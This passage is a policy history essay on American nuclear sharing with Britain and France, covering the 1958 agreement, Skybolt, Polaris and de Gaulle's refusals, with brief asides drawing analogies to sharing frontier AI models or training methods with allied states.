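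When Churchill returned as prime minister in 1951, he found that Attlee's governments had hidden from Parliament a budget of about £100 million for the bomb. In July 1954 his own cabinet agreed to build a hydrogen bomb, partly for a reason that had little to do with American secrecy. The chiefs of staff had warned ministers in June that the United States might start a "forestalling" war against the Soviet Union, and argued that a Britain with its own hydrogen bomb could be on terms with both powers. In Snyder's language, this was fear of entrapment, since Soviet retaliation could have destroyed Britain in a war that Washington had chosen. Ministers hoped that a bomb of their own would make American leaders listen. Sharing more weapon designs with Britain would not have removed that fear, because having them would not have given Britain a say over when America went to war.

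### Why sharing came back

The British programme had technical trouble in May 1957, when its first thermonuclear test yielded 300 kilotons, 30% of what the designers wanted. It produced 1.8 megatons on 8 November. It would be natural to suppose that this success persuaded the Americans to share again, but President Eisenhower had already agreed on 24 October to ask Congress to amend the 1946 Act. He had long regarded the Act as a mistake, and on 4 October the Soviet Union had launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which made pooling Western science look urgent. (Harold Macmillan, by now prime minister, was meanwhile playing down a fire in the Windscale reactor for fear of alarming Congress.)

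The November test still came well before Congress voted in June 1958. It mattered because the new rule let the United States help an ally improve its weapons only if that ally had already made "substantial progress" in developing them. Congress's atomic energy committee explained that a few test explosions would not be enough. The ally had to be able to make a variety of weapons on its own, with laboratories, factories, a test site and trained staff. In the preamble to that summer's treaty, the UK government's *Co-operation on the Uses of Atomic Energy for Mutual Defence Purposes* (1958), the two governments recorded that both had made such progress.

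There was a sensible case for the condition, since it meant that American help would only improve the weapons of an existing nuclear power, not create a new one. But it also rewarded allies for becoming nuclear powers. In the invented example from the last section, an ally that had never had access expected to gain 450 from trying to build, at a cost of 500, so it did not try. Suppose that success would also earn it American help worth 200. With a 30% chance of success, this reward adds 60 to the expected gain, raising it to 510, so the ally tries to build. The reward matters most to allies that are already close to becoming nuclear powers, because they are the most likely to earn it.

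The rule came too late to explain the British bomb, which was already six years old. But British governments had long acted as though such a rule existed. In 1952 they hoped a successful test would persuade Washington to restore the partnership, but it did not. By 1957 they had a much larger programme to show. British ambitions helped to produce the 1958 agreement, which fits the prediction that a supplier becomes more willing to share as an ally nears success. A supplier of AI would create a similar incentive if it taught advanced training methods only to allies that already had laboratories close to the frontier.

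### What each side got in 1958

The treaty allowed each government to give the other classified information on atomic weapons when it judged this necessary to improve the other's ability to design and make them. The United States also agreed to sell Britain one complete nuclear propulsion plant for a submarine, the information needed to build and run it, and enough enriched uranium to fuel it for ten years. Neither side would transfer finished atomic weapons. Macmillan told the House of Commons that a 1959 amendment also let Britain buy parts of atomic weapons other than warheads, and allowed nuclear materials to move in both directions (Hansard, 7 May 1959).

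American officials soon gave the British details of nine weapons. Britain adopted one of them, the Mark 28, and made its own version, Red Snow, with changes to meet British safety requirements. American scientists at the early meetings seem to have been surprised by how much the British had worked out for themselves, and they took an interest in some British designs. Britain also supplied the United States with plutonium and, outside the treaty, provided bases for American missiles and submarines.

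In return, Britain agreed to use what it received only for defence plans in the two countries' mutual interest, and not to pass anything on to a third country without American permission. This gave the Americans some control over whether Britain could help other allies develop a bomb.

Britain could stop getting new American help even while the treaty remained in force. Either government could end the exchange of information only at the end of the first ten years, or of any five-year period after that, and had to give a year's notice. But the treaty also let each side decide what to pass on. According to Frank Panton, a British official involved in the exchanges, American presidents authorised nothing new between 1965 and 1971 or 1972, and technical discussions dried up or stayed within what earlier permissions allowed.

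The two governments have kept renewing the agreement. *Cooperation on the Uses of Atomic Energy for Mutual Defense Purposes* (2014), the amended text, still includes the statement about substantial progress. The governments affirm immediately afterward that the spread of atomic weapons technology endangers them both.

### Skybolt

By the late 1950s Britain could make warheads but was finding it hard to deliver them. Its bombers would soon be unable to get through Soviet defences, and it was spending heavily on a land-based ballistic missile called Blue Streak. In April 1960 the cabinet abandoned Blue Streak on the advice of the chiefs of staff. In June it approved buying Skybolt, an American missile that bombers could launch from a distance. Skybolt would carry a British warhead and keep the bombers useful into the later 1960s, but the Americans had not yet tested it.

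This was the clearest case of sharing replacing British work. The government gave up developing its own long-range missile when it expected to get one from the United States, and it didn't start another when that missile didn't arrive.

On 11 December 1962 the Kennedy administration announced that it was cancelling the Skybolt missile. Macmillan's government accused the Americans of trying to force an end to the British deterrent, and Washington replied that its reasons were purely technical and financial. *The Skybolt Missile Cancellation* (1995) examines this dispute. President Kennedy asked Richard Neustadt, a political scientist who advised him, to find out what had gone wrong. Neustadt's report, written for Kennedy alone and classified for thirty years, was published as *Report to JFK* (Neustadt, 1999). It treats the crisis as a massive misunderstanding, in which Macmillan had assumed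 all along that Washington would go ahead with the missile and sell it to him.

In a July memorandum, Neustadt (1964) warned officials about the risk of another Skybolt, by which he meant a case in which the two governments' interests differed and each made matters worse by misreading the pressures and procedures on the other side. This is more worrying for a dependent ally than a deliberate plot would be. An ally can try to avoid provoking its supplier, but it can do little about a budget review in the supplier's capital whose consequences neither government has thought through. It also cannot easily tell afterwards whether it was the target.

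### Polaris and the "supreme national interests" clause

Macmillan met Kennedy at Nassau a week after the announcement. The American Presidency Project's *Joint Statement Following Discussions With Prime Minister Macmillan* lists the offers he turned down. Kennedy proposed finishing Skybolt as a joint project, with each country paying half the remaining development cost. Macmillan declined because people now doubted it would work and nobody knew what it would cost. He also refused Hound Dog, another air-launched missile, on technical grounds. He wanted Polaris, a missile fired from submerged submarines.

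Kennedy agreed to supply Polaris missiles without warheads. Britain would build the submarines and warheads, and would assign the force to NATO except where the British government decided that "supreme national interests" were at stake. (Kennedy made a similar offer to France.) Within ten days of losing Skybolt, Macmillan had obtained a better missile. According to Time's *Foreign Relations Beyond Skybolt*, Polaris was already in service and had a range of 1,800 miles, nearly twice the range planned for Skybolt.

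The meaning of the exception was disputed from the start. Peter Thorneycroft, the defence minister, told Parliament that Britain had an "absolute right" to use its weapons for any purpose if it decided that supreme national interests were at stake, and that the decision was Britain's alone (Hansard, 23 January 1963). The Spectator (1962) reported that British and American commentators were interpreting the agreement in opposite ways. Its own view was that the agreement let the totally independent deterrent die.

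Ministers were less confident in private than Thorneycroft sounded in public. On 26 December Macmillan asked for a paper on British alternatives in case the Nassau deal collapsed. At a meeting on 31 December Edward Heath, then a minister at the Foreign Office, said the affair had shown how dependent Britain was, and that the Americans might cancel again if the two governments disagreed strongly over policy. Thorneycroft replied that Britain could not afford to develop a "reinsurance system of its own" from scratch. On 28 January, after a briefing on the time and cost of an alternative, he ruled out going any further.

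That month is the closest the British record comes to a direct test of how an ally responds to losing something it relies on. If the theory is right, Britain should have tried harder to build its own missile. Ministers did order a study, but they dropped it within five weeks. Kennedy had agreed to a replacement almost at once, so Britain never had to do without, and ministers thought the country couldn't afford an independent missile. If Kennedy had offered Macmillan nothing, the cost would still have been an obstacle.

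Kennedy offered a replacement quickly partly because Britain could already make its own warheads and build submarines, so he had to supply only the missile. A country with nothing of its own to contribute would have had less bargaining power. Kennedy also had reasons to avoid a public break with a close ally two months after the Cuban missile crisis.

### Keeping up with a moving system

Labour's 1964 manifesto, written in opposition, mocked Polaris, predicting that it would not be independent, British or a deterrent. Once in office, Harold Wilson told the cabinet that work on some of the submarines was too far along to cancel. A small committee had already decided privately that Britain would need at least three if NATO ever broke up, and ministers settled on four in January 1965. They were keeping an alliance while preparing for its failure, which theorists call hedging.

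From June 1969 the Polaris submarines had the main responsibility for British deterrence. Britain kept control of firing, and no commander could launch without the prime minister's specific authority. But by then the Soviet Union was building missile defences around Moscow, and the US Navy was moving to a newer missile, Poseidon. In September 1973 the defence secretary, Lord Carrington, doubted whether Congress would approve its sale to Britain. Former insiders recalled in the British Academy's *Cabinets and the Bomb* that Heath, now prime minister, was also wary of locking Britain further into American systems. He was interested in possibly working with France later. His ministers nevertheless ruled out French cooperation that October. They chose to modify Polaris to get past the Moscow defences.

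This project, eventually called Chevaline, shows roughly what it cost Britain to develop even part of a missile system independently. A paper for ministers in 1974 put the cost of improving Polaris at about £170 million over ten years. The estimate for Chevaline was £810 million by 1977 and £1 billion in 1980, when the government finally told Parliament about the project. Inflation explains only part of the rise, since the last figure was £530 million in 1972 prices. Chevaline went to sea in 1982. Britain had not worked entirely alone, because it had tested a related device at the American site in Nevada in 1974.

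In January 1979, James Callaghan obtained President Carter's agreement to supply the Trident missile if a British cabinet asked for it, and Margaret Thatcher's government later did. It chose the C4 version in 1980, then switched to the more advanced D5, which the US Navy was adopting. Britain's first Trident submarine began patrols in December 1994. In 2006, Tony Blair and George W. Bush exchanged letters on extending the missile's life and keeping any successor compatible with British submarines. The House of Commons voted by 409 to 161 in March 2007 to renew the system.

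Polaris was more like model weights held on an ally's soil than like hosted access, because Washington could refuse to supply the next version but could not switch off the missiles Britain already had. But British submarines patrolled with Polaris for 27 years. An ally that received weights would have to return to its supplier much more often, which would give the supplier many more chances to refuse or add conditions.

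### Did sharing tame the British deterrent or keep it alive?

The division of work changed a good deal between the first bombs and Trident.

| | First atomic bombs, 1950s | Polaris, 1969–96 | Trident, from 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warhead | British | British-made, using shared American knowledge | British-made, using shared American knowledge |
| Means of delivery | British bombers | American missiles | American missiles |
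| Submarine | None | British | British |
| Decision to fire | British | British, though normally assigned to NATO | British, though normally assigned to NATO |
| What American withdrawal would threaten | Little | Support and the next missile | Support and the next missile |

On one reading, sharing restrained Britain's nuclear programme. Britain stopped developing its own long-range missiles, based later warheads partly on American designs, and put its force at NATO's disposal in all but the most extreme circumstances. It also lowered its aims. In February 1960, before Britain cancelled its Blue Streak missile, an official study for Macmillan concluded that Britain should keep a force that its allies accepted as a significant contribution to Western deterrence. Only one of those involved, the chief of the air staff, thought the force should be able to deter Russia by itself. In 1964, Wilson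 told his cabinet that the government no longer contemplated an independent nuclear force.

Britain's freedom to use the weapons is harder to judge, because no crisis has tested it. In November 1956, when Britain and France invaded Egypt against American wishes, the Soviet prime minister threatened both countries with rockets. A British government might want to invoke supreme national interests in such a situation. Under the Polaris arrangements, it could have threatened retaliation without asking Washington, and an American refusal could not have stopped a submarine at sea from firing. Heath worried that an angry enough American government could cut off support afterwards, and that the force would then decline with no British missile to replace it. This dependence took away much of Britain's freedom to sustain a quarrel with the United States.

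The other reading is that sharing helped Britain keep its deterrent. The cabinet bought Skybolt to prolong the life of bombers that were becoming obsolete. Macmillan recommended Polaris to his colleagues in January 1963 because it would extend the deterrent for an "almost indefinite" period. American missiles also made the force cheap enough to keep despite opposition. In 1967, two weeks after the government devalued the pound, the Treasury and another economic ministry urged giving up nuclear weapons completely. They might have found more support if ministers had also been paying to develop a missile.

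Sharing even gave Britain a reason to keep paying for its own bomb. In September 1966 Wilson's nuclear committee discussed whether Britain could still count on American cooperation in nuclear defence if it gave up its weapons. Under the 1958 rule, a partner qualified for help by having a weapons programme, so Britain would presumably have lost some of its access to American nuclear knowledge and plans if it disarmed.

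The two readings are compatible if they measure capability differently. An independent capability is one that a state can build, run and improve without another's permission, and sharing clearly reduced Britain's. By the looser measure of whether Britain has nuclear weapons that it can decide to fire, sharing probably preserved its capability. Sharing therefore suited a supplier that wanted Britain to depend on it, but not one that wanted Britain to have no bomb.

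How much sharing helped preserve Britain's deterrent depends on what Macmillan's government would have done without Polaris. Thorneycroft's judgement that Britain could not afford its own system suggests that the force would have ended as its bombers went out of service. But Dalton and Cripps had said much the same about the enrichment plant in 1946, when Britain was far poorer, and their colleagues overruled them. With a cheap American missile on offer, Macmillan's cabinet had little reason to find out how much it would pay for a British one.

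## Why did France build its own deterrent, and would American help have stopped it?

France paid for the kind of missile force that Macmillan's ministers thought Britain could not afford, even though France had been the poorer country in 1945. It built its first bomb without American help and tested it on 13 February 1960. Three years later it turned down the Polaris missiles that Britain had just accepted. The French programme was already several years old when Charles de Gaulle returned to power in June 1958, though people often attribute all of this to him.

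### From Paris to the Sahara

French physicists were among the world's leaders in 1939. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris showed that a splitting uranium atom releases several neutrons, which made a chain reaction look possible. When Germany invaded in 1940, two members of the team fled to England with most of the world's heavy water, a rare liquid that some reactors need. They and a few other French scientists later worked on the Anglo-Canadian part of the wartime project. The French state had no part in it, and the Quebec Agreement barred Britain from telling France about it without American consent. So France ended the war with some reactor scientists but nobody who had designed a bomb. It also had no American promise of cooperation like the one to Britain that Congress later overrode.

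In October 1945 de Gaulle, then head of the provisional government, founded an atomic energy commission (CEA). It did no weapons work at first. Joliot-Curie, its scientific head, was a communist who opposed a French bomb, and the government dismissed him in 1950. In July 1952 parliament approved a plan for reactors that would produce plutonium, and deputies rejected a communist amendment to forbid military use. The government could justify the plan without deciding whether to build weapons, because France had uranium ore but no plant to enrich it, and reactors that burn natural uranium make plutonium as they run.

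Pierre Guillaumat, who ran the commission's administration from 1951 to 1958, fought hardest against European treaties. Theatrum Belli's *5 février 1956 : la France posait les fondements de sa souveraineté nucléaire* recounts that the proposed European Defence Community, a joint army with West Germany, would have limited France to 500 grams of plutonium a year. The Nagasaki bomb contained about six kilograms, so France would have needed about twelve years to collect enough for a bomb of that size. The French parliament rejected the treaty in August 1954. The first reactor at Marcoule, in southern France, started up in 1956 and could make ten kilograms a year.

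That autumn the prime minister, Pierre Mendès France, took the first steps towards a weapon. His government set up a committee on military uses of atomic energy in October, and on 26 December he discussed a bomb with ministers, officers and officials. Indian Defence Review reports that they decided to build one, but Mendès France later insisted he had approved only preparatory studies. Two days after the meeting, the commission got a weapons office called the Bureau of General Studies. His government fell in February 1955, but the defence ministry kept funding the programme.

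Guy Mollet, the socialist who became prime minister in January 1956, at first wanted France to renounce nuclear weapons as part of Euratom, a planned European atomic energy community. That November, during the Suez crisis, France and Britain invaded Egypt. Washington used Britain's need for dollars to make Britain stop, and France could not continue alone. In December the defence minister, Maurice Bourgès-Maunoury, told the American ambassador that nearly all the important political groups now agreed on producing nuclear weapons. The ambassador concluded that Mollet had changed his mind, according to an American letter published by the National Security Archive.

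French ministers briefly considered sharing the work. In November 1957, weeks after Sputnik, the defence ministers of France, Italy and West Germany signed a secret agreement to develop weapons together, including nuclear ones, and the next spring they agreed to split the cost of an enrichment plant in France. De Gaulle ended the nuclear part soon after taking office, but he may still have wanted his neighbours' money. The American diplomat Stoessel (1959), in *Memorandum of Conversation*, recorded a French colleague's account of a plan in which France alone would make the weapons, with German and Italian funding, and then share them out under conditions like those Washington attached to American bombs in Europe.

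Félix Gaillard, one of the last prime ministers of the Fourth Republic, gave the order to test. ICAAD's *The Major Decisions That Led to the French Nuclear Tests* dates his decision in principle to the beginning of 1958. He signed the order in April, days before his government fell, and in July de Gaulle's government confirmed the first quarter of 1960 as the date.

### Which explanation fits the dates?

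Gaillard ordered the test almost three months before Eisenhower signed the law that let the United States help Britain's weapons programme, on 2 July 1958, so anger at Britain's privileges cannot explain the decision. Until that law, Congress had refused such help to both countries. French leaders also resented Britain's position as a nuclear power, which it had held since 1952, but that resentment is closer to a concern with status.

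Status is difficult to test as a motive because France wanted to be a great power throughout the period, so that wish cannot explain why anything happened in 1954 or 1958 in particular. Still, there is some direct evidence for it. In a French note on Euratom from the mid-1950s, published by the European history archive CVCE (1997), an official called it "unthinkable" for France to renounce weapons that America, Britain and the Soviet Union went on making. West Germany had promised in October 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its soil, so a French promise would have given France the same status as the country it had helped to defeat.

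Fear of abandonment fits the programme's changes of pace better than its start. In the spring of 1954 Washington declined to bomb the Vietnamese forces besieging the French army at Dien Bien Phu, and Mendès France's meetings followed within months. Suez then removed most of the political opposition. But parliament had funded the plutonium reactors in 1952, before either event. In December 1957 the United States offered to station nuclear warheads in Europe for its NATO allies' use, but Gaillard still ordered a test four months later. If fear of abandonment was driving the programme, a more credible American commitment should have slowed it. Gaillard's order therefore counts against that explanation, unless the French thought the offer no more credible than earlier promises because Americans would keep custody of the warheads.

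The momentum of the atomic commission most easily explains the early years. Fourth Republic governments lasted about six months on average, while Guillaumat stayed for seven years. The political scientist Lawrence Scheinman argued in 1965 that a small group of administrators, officers and politicians had guided nuclear policy while cabinets came and went. This group could not carry out a test on its own, because that required a large budget and the prime minister's signature. But by the time Suez changed ministers' minds, its work had given France a running reactor and a weapons office, so the politicians were deciding whether to complete a capability that France nearly had.

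The historian Vaïsse (1992), in *Le choix atomique de la France (1945-1958)*, concludes that competition among allies influenced France's choice more than the threat from the enemy did. This suggests that a stronger American guarantee might not have been enough, because it would have protected France from its enemies without raising its rank among its allies.

### What de Gaulle wanted

De Gaulle explained his position to John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, in Paris on 5 July 1958. Dulles conceded that allies might doubt whether a distant power would use nuclear weapons for them. He proposed a system in which NATO weapons would be used at once if a major attack came, under plans made in advance, without waiting for a political decision in Washington. He also proposed that French troops train with the weapons and that America help France develop nuclear propulsion for submarines.

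According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (Office of the Historian, 1958), de Gaulle said he would happily take American weapons, or American help in making French ones, because either would save money. But he had little interest in weapons that France could fire only on the order of the United States or of NATO's commander, who was an American general. He insisted that weapons on French soil be under French control, though the United States could be associated with that control. He added that France would have atomic bombs in any case, even if it took 25 years to build a significant force.

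An ally with hosted access to a model in a data centre on its own soil is in much the same position as a French squadron with American bombs under American custody.

De Gaulle also feared being dragged into America's wars. At the same meeting he warned Dulles against Western intervention in Lebanon, and ten days later American marines landed there. That September, in his *Lettre et mémorandum du général de Gaulle au général Eisenhower* (1958), de Gaulle cited the crises in the Middle East and the Taiwan Strait as proof that the alliance shared risks but not decisions. He proposed a new organisation to make joint decisions on world security and draw up strategic plans, including plans for using nuclear weapons. He discussed the proposal only with Washington and London, and made any further French participation in NATO depend on it.

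The American government would not agree to a three-power directorate, partly because it expected other allies to resent one. The 1959 *Memorandum From Acting Secretary of State Dillon to President Eisenhower* acknowledges that Washington was "unwilling or unable" to meet the French demands fully. Washington instead held some three-power talks on Africa and the Far East.

De Gaulle explained his reasoning most clearly in a private letter of 25 May 1959, *Letter From President de Gaulle to President Eisenhower*. He expressed only regret that American secrecy forced France to rediscover everything at enormous cost. He considered American control over the decision to use nuclear weapons much more serious, because a nuclear war started by or against the United States would immediately expose France to destruction. No country, he wrote, could entrust its life or death entirely to another, however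 friendly. Until France had a say in that decision, it would not let the Americans store nuclear weapons on its territory unless it controlled them.

De Gaulle's best-known argument was that the United States might abandon France. Once Soviet missiles could reach American cities, an American president who used nuclear weapons to save Paris would be risking New York, and de Gaulle asked Kennedy in 1961 whether any president would make that trade. A French president would have no such doubts about defending Paris. The French force could be small because it only had to threaten more damage than France was worth to an attacker.

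Critics replied that a French president would also hesitate to use the bomb against the Soviet Union, because doing so would mean the end of France. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said in June 1962 that small independent forces were expensive, soon out of date and unconvincing as a deterrent. De Gaulle's argument also implied that West Germany needed its own bombs, which he did not want, because it could not rely on France to risk French cities for an ally.

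This reasoning only partly applies to AI. Keeping a model running for French hospitals does not put New York in danger, so the United States has less reason to fail its ally. France's objection to depending on American decisions applies more easily, because an ally may depend completely on a choice Washington makes for unrelated reasons.

### What Washington offered

American policy changed several times between 1957 and 1963, and the French did not refuse everything.

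| Date | American offer | French response |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Warheads in Europe for NATO forces, in American custody | Gaillard ordered a French test anyway |
| July 1958 | Training with NATO weapons, and help with submarine propulsion | De Gaulle asked for control of any weapons in France |
| May 1959 | Enriched uranium for a prototype submarine reactor on land | Accepted |
| 1962 | Twelve tanker aircraft | Accepted |
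| December 1962 | Polaris missiles, without warheads | Refused |
| July 1963 | Nuclear help if France joined a test ban | Refused |

France accepted the fuel and the aircraft, which left its weapons under its own command, and refused offers that would have limited that command or its freedom to test. The fuel agreement gave France much less than Dulles had suggested. Britain had bought a complete submarine propulsion plant, whereas France got uranium and had to design the reactor itself. Relations had soured since Dulles's suggestion, partly because de Gaulle withdrew the French Mediterranean fleet from NATO command in March 1959.

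Even while McNamara was publicly disparaging small nuclear forces, the Kennedy administration sold France the tanker aircraft that its new Mirage IV bombers needed to reach many of their Soviet targets. Earlier that year, a French general had brought a much longer list of requests to Washington. The Pentagon favoured helping, in part because French purchases would bring back dollars that America was spending on troops in Europe. Opponents feared that West Germany would ask for the same help, and in April Kennedy turned the French down.

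Kennedy reopened the question of nuclear help for France in December 1962, when he wrote to de Gaulle from the Nassau conference. Nine days later he met the French ambassador, Hervé Alphand. Alphand's *Lettre de Hervé Alphand à Maurice Couve de Murville* (1962) reported Kennedy as saying that he wanted to help both Britain and France acquire an effective atomic force, and that France could use its force for the alliance, or alone if its supreme interests were at stake. But Time's *France the Cautious Amorist* quoted American officials as saying that the terms were "similar" to Britain's and could not be "identical". De Gaulle answered "Are you really sure?" when a journalist reminded him that Kennedy was offering him Polaris.

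De Gaulle refused the American offer of Polaris missiles on 14 January 1963, at the press conference where he also vetoed British entry into the European Economic Community. He pointed out that France had neither submarines to carry Polaris nor thermonuclear warheads to put on it. France's first missile submarine did not go on patrol until January 1972. Britain could use the offer because it made suitable warheads with knowledge it had been getting from America since 1958, so nominally similar terms were worth far less to France. Kennedy might have added help with warheads if talks had begun, but de Gaulle would still have objected to assigning the force to NATO.

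Kennedy made a last attempt at nuclear cooperation with France that summer, when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere. France still needed tests to develop a hydrogen bomb. Kennedy told reporters that he recognised France as a nuclear power under the American law that allowed help to such allies, and that the American and British governments had asked how cooperation could develop "if there were a test ban". According to a contemporary newspaper report in Papers Past, he added that the only reply had been de Gaulle's own press conference, which was a refusal. A week later, in *A Further Nuclear Offer to General De Gaulle*, Ball (1963) advised Kennedy that helping the French programme was not in America's interest.

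The bargain was risky for France, which would have given up testing, its means of progress, in return for American information that a later president or Congress could cut off. De Gaulle had told Dulles five years earlier that he would not join any test suspension, whatever world opinion thought, because he saw it as a way to keep France from becoming an atomic power.

### Could a better offer have worked?

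American help might have stopped France from building its own deterrent. De Gaulle told Eisenhower in a letter that the question would look quite different if America had let France benefit from its achievements. Eisenhower was sympathetic. The historian Marc Trachtenberg argues in *A Constructed Peace* (1999) that Eisenhower seriously wanted to share nuclear weapons with the European allies, but that Congress and parts of his own government stood in the way. On this view, the two leaders could have reached an understanding in 1958 or 1959 if American law had allowed it.

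Other evidence suggests that de Gaulle would have found a reason to refuse. In *This was de Gaulle* (1994), a memoir by his former information minister Peyrefitte, de Gaulle says that he wrote his 1958 memorandum because he was looking for a way out of NATO, and that he made demands he was sure the allies would reject. He said this years later, so he may have been presenting a failed proposal as a clever plan. Burgess's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that a French envoy told the American ambassador to NATO at the time that everything else could be settled if the two sides agreed on how to make decisions about using atomic weapons. The envoy insisted that the problem was not secrets about how to make them.

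Much of this disagreement comes from different ideas of what an American offer was supposed to stop. American help could certainly have replaced some French work, such as developing a separate submarine reactor or the years of research on a hydrogen bomb. But only an offer that gave France the final decision to fire would have answered de Gaulle's main complaint, and with that power over American-made weapons, France would have been a nuclear state. In the calculation from the theory, only such an offer would have much reduced p, the chance that France would have to do without a deterrent when it needed one. Every other offer either made a French force cheaper to build or required France to trust an American decision.

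Washington was not clearly trying to stop France. Dulles wanted NATO members not to feel compelled to build their own nuclear forces, but he told de Gaulle that he did not mean France, whose programme was its own affair. American officials in the 1950s did not yet see an ally's first bomb as a disaster to prevent by almost any means, so the record contains no offer meant to be generous enough to get France to give up its programme.

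The best opportunity to stop the French bomb probably came before de Gaulle, in 1956, when Mollet was ready to renounce it for the sake of Euratom. American opposition to the invasion of Egypt then changed French minds, and no amount of reactor fuel would have made up for that. Washington had its own reasons to oppose the invasion, and it could hardly have backed a colonial war to keep France from going nuclear. By the summer of 1958 France had a reactor, a weapons team and a test date, so any American offer had to compete with a bomb less than two years away.

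### Secret help in the 1970s

After de Gaulle resigned in 1969, Washington helped the French nuclear force it had failed to prevent. The public learned of this in May 1989, when the Princeton political scientist Richard Ullman published "The Covert French Connection", based on interviews with former officials. Ullman dated the start of the programme to 1973. History News Network's *Documents from Nixon and Ford Administrations Show U.S. Assistance* (2011) summarises papers, declassified after Ullman's article, that date it to 1970–71.

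France asked the United States for help with its ballistic missiles soon after Richard Nixon took office, and a 1971 agreement allowed the Americans to advise on making existing French missiles more reliable. The two countries also discussed weapons safety, and the American team was impressed to find French safety measures as good as its own, according to a summary of the talks from the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute.

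Nixon went further in June 1973, when he offered President Georges Pompidou help with the nuclear programme at no "political price". The next month the French armed forces minister, Robert Galley, secretly visited Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, at the White House. According to the White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1973), Galley said France was about fifteen years behind in missile technology. He said it would reach the Americans' 1969 level by 1982, and that Soviet defences might by then stop its missiles. He wanted technical knowledge rather than hardware, because France meant to build the weapons itself.

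American law made it risky to hand over warhead designs, so the two sides used "negative guidance". French scientists described several possible solutions to a problem, and an American expert told them which ones would fail. This spared the French from working on those solutions without revealing a design to them. Sonnenfeldt (1973), in *Nuclear Cooperation with France*, listed this kind of advice on the "trigger", the fission bomb that sets off a hydrogen bomb. The programme also covered the feasibility of putting several warheads on one missile, underground testing, and ways to get past Soviet defences. Except for information about those defences, the Americans could share nothing classified above "confidential", the lowest level of official secrecy.

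Kissinger's staff hoped for influence in return. Sonnenfeldt expected the programme to create "a degree of French dependence" and let Washington control the pace. Influence was harder to gain than it had seemed. Early in 1974 American defence officials slowed the cooperation because France had opposed them at an energy conference in Washington, but one of them observed that French leaders did not much value the safety and warhead-handling work they stood to lose. In February 1975, according to the summaries in the Office of the Historian's *France, 1973–1976*, Kissinger decided to "dribble this out" to keep control and leverage. President Ford approved a larger programme that summer, but in August the new French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, complained that the missile talks were still very slow. He also wanted an American supercomputer, which Washington was reluctant to sell.

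Kissinger had identified the limit on this leverage when he met Galley. A new administration could break a promise to produce missiles, but France would keep the progress it had made with American technical advice. Telling an ally's AI engineers which training methods fail would be just as hard to undo.

It is hard to measure how much time the help saved. France's first submarine missile with several warheads, the M4, entered service only in 1985, so the advice did not obviously save many years. The French strategist Bruno Tertrais, in WMD Junction's *US-French Nuclear Cooperation*, writes that Washington is not known to have provided any warhead design that France could not have developed alone. He judges that France stayed more independent than Britain in technology, industry and operations. The United States learned more about French forces than it otherwise would have, and helped keep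 France close to the Western camp. France still did not return to NATO's military command, which it had left in 1966.

Both governments had reasons to keep their cooperation quiet. French leaders had told voters that the force was entirely French, and American leaders were asking other countries not to build bombs. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Shared A-Secrets With France* reported the White House's reply to Ullman that the cooperation had always been lawful, and was confidential rather than covert because both governments knew about it. Tertrais thinks some of it may have broken the spirit of American law, and possibly the letter. A 1985 agreement gave the cooperation a firmer legal basis.

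Galley boasted to Kissinger in 1973 that the British had no idea how to bring a warhead back through the atmosphere. James Schlesinger, the American defence secretary, explained that they had never had to solve the problem because they bought the equipment from America. America had refused to help either country in 1946 and both had built a bomb, so the refusal alone cannot explain why only Britain came to depend on American missiles. The difference was partly timing. When Congress allowed help in 1958 for allies that had made "substantial progress", Britain had been testing bombs for nearly six years and France had tested none. British ministers could therefore buy American help just as their own missile was becoming too expensive, while France had to go on building. The two governments also wanted different things, and Suez had widened the difference. The British concluded that they must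 never again lose American support, and the French that they must be able to do without it. By August 1963, when Kennedy said that France qualified under the same law as Britain, French factories were already building the Mirage bombers, and de Gaulle had made independence the purpose of the force.

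## Across all American allies, did protection and technology sharing reduce the spread of nuclear weapons?

Britain and France both built nuclear weapons, so neither case can show what keeps an ally from building them. Most American allies never built the bomb, though many considered it. *Atomic Assurance* (Lanoszka 2018) counts about thirty states that have at least considered nuclear weapons since 1945. More than half sided with the United States, and only three had defensive alliances with the Soviet Union. *Article Review 50* (Miller 2016) cites a count in which 12 of 27 American clients explored or pursued the bomb during the Cold War.

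American protection therefore often failed to stop allies from wanting nuclear weapons, but few of them built any. Lanoszka's table of countries that worked on weapons, or ran plants able to make bomb material, includes 13 American treaty allies. The table gives dates for weapons work by six of them (Argentina, Australia, Britain, France, South Korea and Taiwan), and only Britain and France succeeded. The other seven, including West Germany and Japan, had plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium from used reactor fuel, which would shorten the time needed to build a bomb.

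Researchers disagree about why so many allies stopped short of building nuclear weapons. Some think American protection made allies feel safe enough without them, and others think the United States threatened to withdraw that protection if they built them. Both sides rely heavily on the cases of West Germany and South Korea.

### West Germany

West Germany's 1954 promise not to make nuclear weapons covered only its own territory, so a joint project abroad would not break it. Its leaders soon had reason to want such a project. A 1955 NATO exercise simulating nuclear war on alliance territory produced an estimate of more than five million West German casualties. On 13 July 1956 the New York Times reported that the chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to cut the army by a third. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer wrote to Secretary of State Dulles that Europe was losing confidence in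 America's reliability. In October he moved Franz Josef Strauss from the atomic affairs ministry to defence, and his government later joined France and Italy in the secret weapons project that de Gaulle ended in 1958.

Eisenhower wanted to withdraw American troops from Europe, but Washington had not withdrawn a single division. According to *Stuck Onshore* (2024), he complained that America had taken on "a greater position of responsibility than was necessary" there, but could not hand the job over because West Germany was so exposed. The Soviet Union might have attacked before the Europeans were strong enough to defend themselves, so the allies resisted being armed as a substitute for American troops.

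Lanoszka concludes from the events of 1956 that allies judge a nuclear promise largely by the soldiers committed to it. The timing fits his conclusion, but the Soviet Union also crushed an uprising in Hungary that autumn, and Strauss and others cared about their country's rank in NATO as well as its safety.

The United States tried to satisfy West Germany with NATO's "dual-key" arrangements, under which West German aircraft and missiles would deliver American warheads. American officers kept custody of the warheads, so neither government could use them alone. Miller points out that West Germany had a treaty guarantee, hundreds of thousands of American troops on its soil and physical access to American bombs, and was still interested in having its own. Stationing weapons abroad may not add much protection. *To help allies, send security guarantees, not nuclear bombs* (Fuhrmann and Sechser,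 2014) found that an alliance with a nuclear power does more to prevent armed conflict than putting the weapons on the ally's territory. But the study measured the effect on attackers, and a nervous ally may value the weapons anyway.

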